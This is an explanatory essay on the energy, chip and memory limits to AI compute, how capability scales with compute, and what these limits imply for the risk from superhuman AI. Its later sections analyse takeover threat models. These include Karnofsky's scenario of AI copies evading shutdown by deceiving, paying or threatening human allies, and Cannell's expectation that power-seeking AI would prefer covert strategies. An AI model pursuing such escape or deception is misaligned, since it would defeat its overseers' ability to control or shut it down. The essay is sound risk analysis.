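Data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. That is roughly double in five years, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. In the United States, data centres used 4.4 per cent of electricity in 2023, and a government projection cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* puts their share at 6.7 to 12 per cent in 2028.

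Local power supply can fall short well before global supply does. The Stratos project in Utah would use more electricity than the rest of the state if its developers built all 9 gigawatts. Kiplinger reports that opposition and lawsuits have delayed the start of work. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 71 per cent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Existing campuses also have to wait for power lines. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* describes a 921-megawatt site in Virginia where the utility plans new lines to supply another 600 megawatts by 2028.

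Chips and buildings cost far more than electricity. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate has about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and an estimated investment of over 400 billion dollars, or about 57 million dollars per megawatt. At that price, a terawatt of data centres, which would use only a twentieth as much energy as the world does now, would cost 57 trillion dollars, around half of the world's yearly economic output.

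Memory is scarce too. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three main makers of memory chips, announced that it would leave the consumer market to serve larger customers, as demand from data centres surged. The 2026 chips that a megawatt can power have barely enough memory to hold one brain's connections, so a memory shortage could limit the number of different minds that can run before electricity does.

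Forethought expects these obstacles to matter within a decade. Its paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they meet limits on power and other inputs. That is 4 orders of magnitude, compared with the 11 that Forethought's note allows for better chips and energy on Earth.

Growth could slow even earlier if investors stop raising their budgets. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training systems could become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, when each would cost $140 billion. If budgets then stayed constant, it projects that their capacity would grow only 1.4-fold a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

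### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid shortages of land and grid power by putting data centres in orbit or at sea. Google announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025, with two test satellites planned for early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* reports that Panthalassa raised 250 million dollars for floating data centres powered by waves.

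A solar panel in an orbit with constant sunlight receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, roughly seven times the average on the ground. At 20 per cent efficiency, generating a gigawatt takes 3.7 square kilometres of panels. Radiating the heat at 300 kelvin takes another 2.2 square kilometres of radiators, or less if they run hotter.

Weight is a further obstacle. At 13 tonnes per megawatt, the servers alone for a one-gigawatt site weigh 13,000 tonnes. A rocket that could lift 100 tonnes would need 130 flights to launch them, and more for the panels and radiators. Lighter hardware and cheaper launches would help, but moving servers to orbit would not increase the supply of chips and memory.

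If SpaceX launched all one million satellites and each had 100 kilowatts for its computers, together they would use 100 gigawatts, almost twice what the world's data centres drew in 2025. The Sun puts out about four million billion times as much power.

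## How much intelligence more computation yields

Better chips, more power and better software could multiply effective compute by many orders of magnitude. Counting in brain-equivalents gives the number of minds this growth could support, but not how capable each would be. A mind with ten times a person's computation might be far more capable than a person or only slightly more.

### A smartest program exists

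Paul Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that whether intelligence has an upper bound depends on what people mean by the word, as it does for strength. He thinks there is probably no bound if programs can be any length and use any amount of computation, but that there must be one for a fixed amount of computation. For example, there are only finitely many different sets of 10⁴⁰ operations, so one of them must be the best by any particular notion of "best".

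The argument is sound, but it gives no way to find that program or to tell how clever it would be. Even 100 operations, each combining any two of 100 stored values, can be arranged in about 10⁴⁰⁰ ways, far too many to search. Which program is best also depends on how programs are judged, because the best chess player is unlikely to be the best negotiator. The 10⁴⁰ operations the argument allows would take a megawatt of 2026 chips, running at 7×10¹⁸ operations per second, about 45 trillion years.

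Christiano also described a bound for an agent with a fixed goal. If the agent is a small box somewhere in the universe, some way of responding to what it observes must serve its goal best. But finding it would almost certainly involve simulating every universe the box might be in, which would be exponentially slow or worse. No physical machine could reach this bound, so it sets no practical limit on how much intelligence a megawatt could yield.

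### Fifty IQ points for ten times the computation

Many people in the AI industry expect intelligence to grow with the logarithm of computation, so that each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount of intelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, according to *Intelligence = log(Compute)*, a post on the blog "just a tourist".

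What developers actually measure is a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss and finds that

accuracy ∝ compute^0.05

Ten times the computation raises accuracy by 12 per cent, 50,000 times raises it by 72 per cent, and about a million times doubles it. The relationship is a power law, but its exponent is so small that it looks much like a logarithm over a few orders of magnitude.

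Accuracy at predicting text is hard to relate to human ability, so a rough conversion proposed in 2026 uses IQ, a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. By this conversion, each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

The estimate comes from comparing two sets of curves. Psychologists who design IQ tests often model a person's chance of answering a question correctly as

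chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)/s))

where s sets how sharply the chance rises with ability. It climbs from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of about 4.4 × s. For typical questions that range is 25 to 70 IQ points or more, and 50 is a fair average, which makes s about 11 points.

AI models' scores on a test follow a similar S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. On most tests, scores rise from 10 to 90 per cent as effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude to two orders of magnitude, with an average of about one. If the same rise in success represents the same rise in ability, one order of magnitude of effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points.

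At that rate, going from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 takes 18 OOMs. This is also Forethought's total for better software and chips near Landauer's limit, so a fixed megawatt could only just support an IQ of 1000. With conventional chips the total is 14 OOMs, which would add 700 points. Training data would have to grow too, by about 9 OOMs, and much of it would have to be better than anything people have written. Developers can generate such data fairly easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but data for geology or town planning would require new research.

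### How far to trust the rate

People who design AI tests also influence the shape of the curves. They don't release tests that models already pass, and they choose questions hard enough to last, so a typical test lasts about a year. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If it had grown a hundredfold a year, designers would presumably have written harder tests that also lasted a year, and the same method would have given 25 points per OOM instead of 50.

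The curves are symmetrical and similar in width only on a logarithmic scale, which is a good reason to plot the data that way but doesn't determine the number of IQ points per OOM. The rate also contains an error in the other direction, because it compares scores on whole AI tests with an IQ figure for single questions. An AI test mixes easy and hard questions, so its overall score rises more gradually than success on a single question. Correcting for this would raise the rate.

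*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares the test scores of successive OpenAI models. GPT-4 used roughly 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored 0.5 standard deviations (SD) higher on the SAT, 1.2 higher on the LSAT and 1.9 higher on a calculus exam. OpenAI's later reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each scored about 1 SD higher than the one before in programming and mathematics contests, using perhaps ten times the computation.

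Brain size suggests a higher rate. People whose brains are one SD (12 per cent) larger than average score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. Twenty such increases make a brain ten times larger, which gives a gain of 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs. Redwood Research treats this as the top of a range of 2 to 6 SDs, partly because good health may cause both larger brains and higher scores. The estimate also extends a weak correlation far beyond the range of human brain sizes.

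Another check is to give AI models IQ questions that are kept offline so that they can't appear in the training data. In Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. This probably understates the rate of improvement, because models are much better at some kinds of question than others and their weakest areas lower their total scores.

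The table converts these estimates to a common scale, counting one SD as 15 IQ points and a year of progress as one OOM.

| Evidence | IQ points per OOM | OOMs from IQ 100 to IQ 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline IQ tests | 15 to 20 | 45 to 60 |
| Exams and contests | about 15 | about 60 |
| Widths of test curves | 25 to 100 | 9 to 36 |
| AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go | 30 to 60 | 15 to 30 |
| Brain size and IQ | 30 to 90 | 10 to 30 |

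The last column shows how little anyone can conclude about an IQ of 1000. That score would be 60 standard deviations above the average, and IQ tests rank people against other people, none of whom come near it.

Differences in intelligence between people are hard to fit to a power law in computation. Two people 50 IQ points apart don't have brains that differ tenfold in size or energy use. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) treats how to reconcile the two as an open puzzle. Perhaps people differ mainly in how efficiently they learn, or in the share of the brain they use for abstract reasoning. In either case, the amount of computation explains only part of what an IQ test measures.

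### Applying the rate to one megawatt

The rate of 50 IQ points per OOM applies to the computation used to train a mind, while a megawatt's 50,000 brain-equivalents measure the computation available to run one. Although 50,000 is 4.7 OOMs more than one, multiplying 4.7 by 50 points therefore doesn't show that a megawatt could run a mind 235 IQ points above a person.

As a network gets larger, the computation needed to train it grows faster than the computation needed to run it. Under the Chinchilla rule, a network ten times larger needs ten times as much training data. Each piece of data also takes ten times as much computation to process, so training takes 100 times as much computation, while running the network takes ten times as much. The table applies this rule to a mind that starts at human level.

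| Use of the megawatt | Training computation | Size of each mind | IQ gain | Minds at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the existing mind | unchanged | 1 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Train a better mind for 30 years, then run it | 50,000 times | 224 | 235 | 224 |
| Run one mind that uses all the power | 2.5 billion times | 50,000 | 470 | 1 |

The figure of 235 points is right only for the middle row. A person's learning takes about 30 years of one brain's computation, so 50,000 brain-equivalents working for 30 years supply 50,000 times as much computation. The resulting mind would be 224 times the size of a brain, so the same 50,000 brain-equivalents could run 224 copies of it.

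If human learning takes 10²⁴ operations, training the mind in the bottom row would take 2.5×10³³, or about 11 million years on a megawatt of 2026 chips. In practice, developers train a model at a large site and then run it elsewhere, so the power supply of the machine that runs a model is a poor guide to the model's quality.

Developers can also use the extra running power to let a model think for longer, which improves its answers. These gains depend on the task and may level off, and the 50-point rate doesn't apply to them.

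### What 50,000 copies can do

Copies are most useful when anyone can recognise a right answer and each attempt has an independent chance of finding it. If one mind solves a problem once in 72,000 tries, then 50,000 copies trying once each have about an even chance that at least one succeeds. By the formula for test questions, a single mind would need about 127 more IQ points to have the same chance in one try.

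Running more copies of a model helps most when the copies make different mistakes and their answers are easy to check. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so if one fails to solve a problem, the others may fail too. Some answers are also hard to check. If the copies propose 50,000 different business strategies, somebody still has to choose one, and choosing well may be as hard as devising a good strategy.

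Quality also matters in long tasks. If a project has 20 steps and an error in any one of them ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes correctly in 12 per cent of attempts. A worker who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time does so in 82 per cent. Copies of the less reliable worker can match this by repeating each step, but only if they can detect errors before moving on.

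The gain is also limited by steps that must happen in order, as Amdahl's law describes, and by the need for workers to coordinate. Fifty thousand minds form 1.25 billion pairs, so they can't all keep one another informed. They need managers, summaries and a division of labour, which take time and lose information.

*Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor* sets out an objection, explained at length by Davidson, to the idea that AI workers could rapidly speed up AI research by themselves. Researchers need ideas, but they also need computers to run experiments. If neither can replace the other, adding more AI workers eventually achieves little, because they are all waiting for experiments to finish. Researchers still disagree about how far good ideas can replace experiments.

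For these reasons, developers would probably divide any increase between more copies, higher speed and better quality. Redwood Research guesses that each OOM of software improvement could simultaneously provide three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a gain of about 1.2 SDs in ability. It imagines starting with 20,000 AI researchers, each about as good as the tenth-best human and 50 times as fast. After 6 OOMs, there would be about 20 million, each 200 times as fast as a person and about 6 SDs better than the best humans. Multiplying copies by speed gives the equivalent of 4 billion human workers, without counting the gain in quality.

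### Problems that grow faster than the machine

For some problems, even a huge increase in computation makes little difference. A chess program that examined every possible line of play would have about 35 moves to consider at each turn, so looking one turn further ahead would multiply its work by 35. With 50,000 times the computation, it could look only three turns further ahead. Similarly, each extra binary digit in a secret key doubles the number of possibilities, so a machine 50,000 times faster can search keys only 15 digits longer in the same time.

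Predicting chaotic systems has a similar limit. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 50,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by less than 16 days. More computation can't replace those measurements.

An agent also has trouble predicting a future that depends on its own choices, because a complete model of itself would have to include that same model. Rivals of similar ability make prediction harder still, since each tries to anticipate the others. Nobody has derived a numerical limit on intelligence from these difficulties, and a machine could still predict events far better than people do.

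These examples assume a fixed method, but part of intelligence is finding a better one. Good chess programs, for example, ignore most lines of play. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano discussed RSA, an encryption method that is secure only if nobody can quickly factor very large numbers. As he described it, the informal case for its security is that RSA is safe unless the problem has further structure that an algorithm could exploit. A cleverer mind would be more likely to find such structure if it exists, but nobody can say in advance how many hard problems have a shortcut.

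### Evidence for large returns

How slow logarithmic progress looks depends largely on the scale used to measure it. The returns to computation diminish when measured in IQ points, but they grow faster than the computation does when measured by the odds of success at a fixed task. For example, if ten times the computation takes a model from 10 to 90 per cent on a task, its odds of success rise from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase.

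The same curves imply that if two minds differ by 100 IQ points, the better one succeeds about 99 per cent of the time on a task halfway between them in difficulty, and the other about 1 per cent. The better mind can also look for tasks where its advantage is greatest. A mind with an IQ of 1000 would therefore be something like the top one in a ranking of ten, where each reliably beats the one below.

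Go is the clearest example of a machine passing through the human range and continuing well beyond it. In 25 hours of training, one version of AlphaGo Zero climbed from about the level of the thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best, using less than three times the computation it had used up to then. Redwood Research expects that the best Go program anyone could now train would beat the strongest player from a billion Earths. But few real problems combine fixed rules, unlimited practice games and a clear winner, as Go does.

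A more general comparison is between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of human brains, a difference of roughly half an OOM. At 50 points per OOM, that would be worth only 24 IQ points, or 48 if the larger brain also received proportionally more training. Yet only humans have developed anything like writing, medicine or spacecraft. If the extra brain tissue caused this difference, the returns to computation can be far larger than the IQ estimates suggest.

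Humans and chimpanzees differ in more than brain size. Humans have language, which lets each generation start from what earlier ones learned, and a single person raised without it would not invent a spacecraft. A long childhood also gives people more time to learn. Chimpanzees seem to have fewer synapses per neuron in the neocortex, as Redwood Research mentions, so the gap in computation may be more than threefold. The comparison shows that a modest change in a brain can have very large effects under the right conditions, but it can't give a rate per OOM.

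Ability can also matter more at the top than in the middle. Redwood Research observes that the best research scientists at an AI company seem to achieve much more than the median one. The first mind able to solve a new class of problem may find many valuable ones still unsolved. Later minds at the same level would find fewer, and once a task is done perfectly, more ability adds nothing. Redwood Research thinks steep diminishing returns could begin only a little beyond the human range, despite the large gains within it.

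### Defining intelligence per joule

Theorists have tried to relate intelligence to energy without going through IQ. In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Elija Perrier starts from a list of tasks. Each task i has a weight wᵢ for its difficulty, and a system scores Pᵢ on it, from 0 for failure to 1 for success. The system's intelligence is the weighted total,

I = Σ wᵢPᵢ

This is a practical substitute for an older measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages performance over every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones, and which nobody can compute.

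Perrier then defines watts per intelligence as power divided by I. The main theorem combines Landauer's limit with an assumption that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations N, so that I ≤ αN. It follows that

watts per intelligence ≥ F × kT ln 2 ÷ (α × τ)

where τ is the time taken and F is how much more energy the hardware uses than the minimum. A designer can lower the bound by wasting less energy, which reduces F, or by getting more intelligence from each operation, which raises α.

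For one megawatt at room temperature, the theorem gives

I ≤ α × 3.5×10²⁶ × τ ÷ F

with τ in seconds. The number is the count of bit erasures that a megawatt can pay for each second. Everything uncertain about intelligence is in α, and Perrier gives no value for it. The theorem makes the structure of the problem clear, but it can't tell anyone how intelligent a one-megawatt machine could be.

Perrier links intelligence to irreversibility, arguing that planning is irreversible because an agent merges possible futures and overwrites its memory. But a computer that used Bennett's reversible method could plan while erasing little. Perrier acknowledges that the link is an assumption and that it is unclear how widely it holds.

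Two further theorems apply to systems that change. One limits intelligence per watt when a system moves from state x to state y, and the other limits the gain in intelligence per joule when a system reorganises itself. Both bounds depend on how probable the change is and on the length of the shortest program that could reconstruct the old state from the new one. No general method can compute that length. The bounds also don't include temperature or α, so they can't be converted into a number of watts.

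To measure learning, Takahashi and Hayashi take a hidden description Z of the environment, such as the rules of a game, and count the bits about Z that an agent's memory W gains during an episode:

learning per joule = I(W after; Z | W before) ÷ energy used

I stands for mutual information, and the bar means that it excludes what the agent already knew. The paper shows that if the agent reuses its memory and its entropy is the same at the end of each cycle, it can learn at most one bit for each kT ln 2 of heat it releases. At room temperature that is 3.5×10²⁰ bits per joule.

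They also prove that the limit fails if the energy accounting is incomplete. If the agent is given memory that someone else has already blanked, a reversible operation can copy n bits of Z into it while releasing arbitrarily little heat, provided it runs slowly enough. The agent then seems to learn using almost no energy, but only because the energy used to blank the memory was not counted.

Their worked example compares two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion adjustable connections. The larger model needs 2.98 bits to encode each token of a test text, and the smaller one needs 3.44. On a text of one billion tokens, the larger model saves 4.5×10⁸ bits, but training it took an estimated 4.4×10⁹ joules more. Dividing the saving by the extra energy gives about 0.1 bits per joule, 21 orders of magnitude below the limit. However, the saving is proportional to the length of the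 text, so a test of ten billion tokens would have given 1 bit per joule for the same two models.

The example also fits the diminishing returns in language-model training. If the reducible part of a model's loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of computation, then after a tenfold increase in computation, each additional joule reduces the loss only about an eleventh as much as before.

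Control per joule measures an agent's efficiency by dividing its empowerment by the energy its actions are expected to use. Empowerment is the largest number of bits that an agent's actions can reliably convey to its own later observations. An agent that can bring about any of a million distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of about 20 bits. The result depends on whether the energy total includes what the agent uses while idle.

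Empowerment counts outcomes without weighing their importance. A switch that turns on a lamp and one that shuts down a city's power grid each give one bit of control and take about the same energy to press. A machine's effect on the world therefore depends heavily on what its actions are connected to, which cannot be inferred from its power supply or its bits per joule.

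## What the limits imply for the risk from superhuman AI

An energy limit on machine intelligence would make AI less dangerous only if it stopped machines before they could overpower people, or slowed them down enough for people to react. Cannell argues mainly for the slowdown. He expects AI to become much smarter than people eventually, and in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he disputes only that this could happen within hours or days.

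Speed matters to him because a sudden intelligence explosion would give people only one attempt at controlling the AI. If an AI went from the level of one person to that of a whole civilisation over a weekend, nobody could learn from the first failure.

### A bound on each cycle of self-improvement

New chips take months or years to arrive, so an AI that wanted more hardware within days could only take over existing chips. Cannell assumes that it improves itself by designing a better successor and training it, so a cycle lasts at least as long as the training. In 2023 he put the world's stock of high-end AI chips at under a million. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, a million would supply

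10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP per day

He estimated that training a human-level system takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Much of that range comes from memory access, because a chip can do about a thousand operations in the time it takes to fetch one value, while a brain computes and fetches at similar rates. He also assumed that each further level of ability takes ten times as much computation as the one before, although the increase between successive GPT models has been closer to a hundredfold.

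If human level takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the next level up takes 10²⁷, which is more than all the world's chips could supply in a week. If human level takes 10²⁴, he thought an AI might climb three levels in a week, but by his own figures a week's compute covers only two levels and a little over half of the third.

Even that pace requires nearly all the world's chips. Cannell, who runs a market for rented GPUs, estimated that only about a tenth of these chips were available to rent, and that renting every top-end chip would cost over a million dollars an hour. The AI would also need a huge lead in design over other developers and a way to train one model on chips spread around the world. Without efficient long-distance training, he thought the usable computation would fall 10- to 100-fold and each cycle would take that much longer.

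In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI escapes these limits by inventing molecular machines that build better computers. Cannell thinks living cells are already about as good as such machines can be. Computers made this way would resemble brains in vats and take years to train.

### The same calculation with present chips

Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in that year alone. The daily total is now

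2×10⁷ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7×10²⁷ FLOP

This calculation uses the H100's 16-bit speed. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*). Training at 8 bits would roughly double the total. The table keeps Cannell's other assumptions and counts only completed levels.

| FLOP to train a human-level system | Levels gained in a week, 2023 chips | Levels gained in a week, chips sold through 2025 |
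|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 4 |
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 2 |

Using twenty times as many chips adds only about two levels, because each level takes ten times as much compute as the last. In the bottom row, a third level would take another eight weeks.

Ownership of compute has changed more than the number of levels. Colossus 2 alone has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s, so one company now owns, at a single site, the amount of compute that Cannell thought an AI would have to gather from around the world. A company that devoted such a site to AI self-improvement wouldn't need to steal or rent compute, or train over long distances.

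On the other hand, his estimate for human-level training now looks low. Training Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, five times the top of his range, and the model can't do everything a person can. If human level takes 10²⁸ FLOP instead, the first level above it takes 10²⁹, which would occupy every AI chip in the world for about two months.

The calculation also holds software fixed. If each cycle made training ten times more efficient, the next level would take no more compute than the last, and at 10²⁶ FLOP per level, Colossus 2 could advance about one level a day. Cannell's bound on hardware therefore rules out a sudden explosion only if software can't improve that quickly.

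Cannell gives several reasons to think it can't. Evolution tried many brain designs over hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly produced similar ones, and AI researchers later rediscovered the same general approach. In video games, programmers usually got the most out of a new console within a few years, and no programmer could make a 1970s Atari run a modern game. Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go in about a day. Cannell replies that it used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than a person could in a lifetime, so it learned faster but not from less experience.

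These are reasons to expect gradual progress, but they don't set a limit. Forethought estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. That estimate is mostly guesswork, but nobody has shown that the true figure is near zero. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell agrees that, once molecular machines are set aside, the main point in dispute is how much software can improve.

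### A hundred terawatts

A related argument from the same online debate concerns how powerful a machine could become rather than how fast. Suppose that matching one human brain takes 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts, and that overpowering humanity takes as much brainpower as ten billion people have. Then the machine needs 100 billion GPUs and

10¹⁰ brain-equivalents × 10 kW = 100 TW

That is five times humanity's total energy use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power needed by the AI chips that existed then at just over 10 gigawatts, a ten-thousandth as much.

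Better chips have already weakened the first assumption. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, Nvidia's 2026 system needs about 143 watts per brain-equivalent at 8-bit precision. Ten billion brain-equivalents would need 1.4 terawatts, slightly more than the generating capacity of the United States. Nobody could build that much capacity soon either, so the argument still holds if the second assumption is right.

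Several people in the debate rejected the second assumption. One thought 10 million human minds would probably be enough, and the real requirement might be a hundred times lower. Most human thinking goes into activities unrelated to a struggle for control, such as driving, stacking shelves or relaxing, and large groups coordinate badly. Another participant compared the staff of the rocket company SpaceX with an equal number of schoolchildren, who use about the same energy but could not build a rocket.

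The commenter who proposed the 100-terawatt figure answered that humanity would have its own computers and AI systems on its side. The figure was for inventing a whole new way of making computers, and the commenter conceded that taking over the world would probably need less.

### A brain the size of a factory

A machine can be more powerful than a brain without being more efficient. In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a critic objected that even if Cannell is right about efficiency, an AI could build a brain the size of a factory and outcompete humanity. Human brains use less than 1 per cent of the energy that people produce, which leaves plenty for machines.

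People also use a lot of energy once the calculation includes their food. The brains of 330 million Americans use 6.6 gigawatts, but by one estimate, the food system that feeds them uses about 500 gigawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per person. A chip that matches a brain on 143 watts needs about a tenth of that, though a full comparison would also count the energy used to make and cool the chip.

Cannell accepts that energy is not a tight constraint on early human-level AI, only on a superintelligence that outthinks all of humanity. He calculated that a one-gigawatt power station could support 100 million minds at 10 watts each, but only with brain-like hardware that doesn't exist. With 2023 chips, the same station would power about a million GPUs. A data centre that size would have cost over 100 billion dollars and needed several times as many high-end chips as Nvidia made in a year. He doubted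 that even 100,000 copies of a model produced there could easily disempower humanity.

Amazon's New Carlisle site has since passed one gigawatt. As Cannell expected, no AI running there has disempowered anyone. But these models can't do everything people can, so this doesn't show what 100,000 human-level minds could do.

A single giant AI would be much harder to create than many ordinary ones, so a large population of AIs is more likely. Another commenter assumed that training a human-level model takes 10²⁸ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model 10,000 times larger takes 10⁸ times as much, or 10³⁶ FLOP, which would occupy all the AI chips sold through 2025 for about 1.6 million years. This commenter expected earlier AI systems, smarter than people but not vastly so, to have made human labour obsolete long before anyone trained a model that large.

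### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that such a population of AI systems could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. He asks what would happen if the systems worked together against us, and sets aside whether they would want to.

His count relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Whoever trains the first human-level model must have enough computers to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for running:

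10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run about 300 million copies of the model for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and could look for ways to run more copies on each one.

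Running 300 million copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each on 2026 chips would take about 4.3 gigawatts, roughly the power of four data centres like New Carlisle. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, they would need 43 gigawatts, most of what the world's data centres used in 2025.

The number of copies is proportional to the computation used for training, and Karnofsky chose a training figure suited to AI arriving around 2036. A human-level model trained with less computation would start with fewer copies. If Grok 4's training run had produced a human-level model, the same amount of computation could have run about 160,000 copies for a year.

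One reader pointed out that a developer that rents its computers might spend almost all its money on training and have none left to run copies of the model. Karnofsky replied that someone would probably provide the same amount again once the model had proved valuable.

Karnofsky also considers the obvious defence of switching off the servers. The copies would need computers that people couldn't reach, and he suggests they could get these through human allies, whom they might pay, deceive or threaten. He acknowledges that this part of the argument is speculative. It also requires the copies to stay on the same side. He says there is no clear answer on whether they would, but he thinks shared goals are reasonably likely if developers build their systems in similar ways.

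### How many AI workers exist now

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) makes a similar count for a real company. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of about 80 million workers.

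A token from GPT-5 is often worth less than that. On software tasks that take a person an hour, the model typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

Dividing OpenAI's computation by the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives a much smaller number, about 100,000. This is an estimate of how many brains the same chips might replace if they ran software as good as the brain's, whereas the larger number is a measure of output on tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

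Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. That is a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's population, but about three times Epoch AI's estimate of the number of people working at the leading AI developers. An agent is not equivalent to a person, so these comparisons show only the scale.

### How much capacity a takeover needs

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't think a takeover requires a population as large as the one Karnofsky describes. They argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that machines could approach the physical limits on intelligence, which are far above the human level. Physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences, even before anyone improves the quality of their thinking.

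They add that a strong lead in only one or two respects might be decisive. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same kind of brain as their opponents but defeated much larger societies with relatively small advantages in technology and planning. The conquistadors also relied on local allies and on the diseases they brought, which makes the example less clear, though an AI could look for allies too.

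Cannell hardly disputes that the limits on machine intelligence are high, but high limits don't determine how quickly machines will approach them. He expects machines to become much smarter than people mainly by running faster on far more power. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much of that power a dangerous machine would need.

The lowest estimate in the online debate is 5,000 brain-equivalents, from a participant who remarked that Hitler and Stalin had only one brain each. Both dictators acted through millions of other people, so the comparison suggests that a small group of minds can take power if many people obey them, but not that they can do it alone.

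The table multiplies each proposed requirement by three values for the power needed to match one brain.

| Brain-equivalents needed | At 10 kW each | At 143 W each, 2026 chips | At 20 W each, as efficient as a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 TW | 1.4 TW | 200 GW |
| 300 million | 3 TW | 43 GW | 6 GW |
| 10 million | 100 GW | 1.4 GW | 200 MW |
| 100,000 | 1 GW | 14 MW | 2 MW |
| 5,000 | 50 MW | 0.7 MW | 0.1 MW |

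Moving across a row changes the answer by a factor of 500, and moving down a column changes it by a factor of two million. Every number in the top row is reassuring if a takeover needs ten billion brain-equivalents, but if 100,000 would be enough, one existing site has enough power for them even at 10 kilowatts each. The physics of computation doesn't help to choose the row, which depends on how well the minds cooperate, how many people help them and how well everyone else defends themselves.

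The table also leaves out the quality of the minds. Fewer would be needed if each were much abler than a person.

Sandberg considers energy estimates too loose to be reassuring. He thinks caution means accepting that a technology may work and starting to check the consequences, but that people often mistake pessimism about technology for caution. He also thinks Krauss's forecast of a long delay misses the point, because superintelligence can be a hard problem even if it doesn't arrive soon.

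Cannell also says that even a small chance of destroying the world deserves serious attention. He recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that the chance was negligible before they went ahead. His own conclusion, that a sudden intelligence explosion is possible but unlikely, is weaker than theirs.

He also doesn't think a slow transition would be safe. If AI does cause human extinction, he expects it to happen through gradual economic competition, in which machines can wait but people can't. He expects power-seeking AI systems to prefer covert strategies to open attack. Energy limits might even make this competition worse for people, because they would need the same electricity and land as the machines.

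### Which kinds of explosion the limits slow

Limits on chips and power have a clearer effect on the speed of progress. Forethought estimates that the number of AI workers at a given level of ability can grow about 25-fold a year:

2.5 (more computers to run them) × 10 (cheaper to run) = 25

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. If AI systems ever did as much research as people, and their effort kept growing at its own much faster rate, they would be doing 25 times as much as people a year later.

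If instead the supply of chips and power stopped growing, the factor of 2.5 would disappear, and so would much of the factor of 10, which comes partly from training runs that grow 4.5-fold a year. The only remaining source of growth would be better algorithms, which make training about three times as efficient each year. The AI population would then grow about threefold a year rather than 25-fold.

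But that threefold rate reflects the work of human researchers. In an explosion driven only by software, AI systems would do the research themselves, and no energy limit would directly stop them from finding better algorithms. A fixed power supply could still slow them by limiting how many experiments they run.

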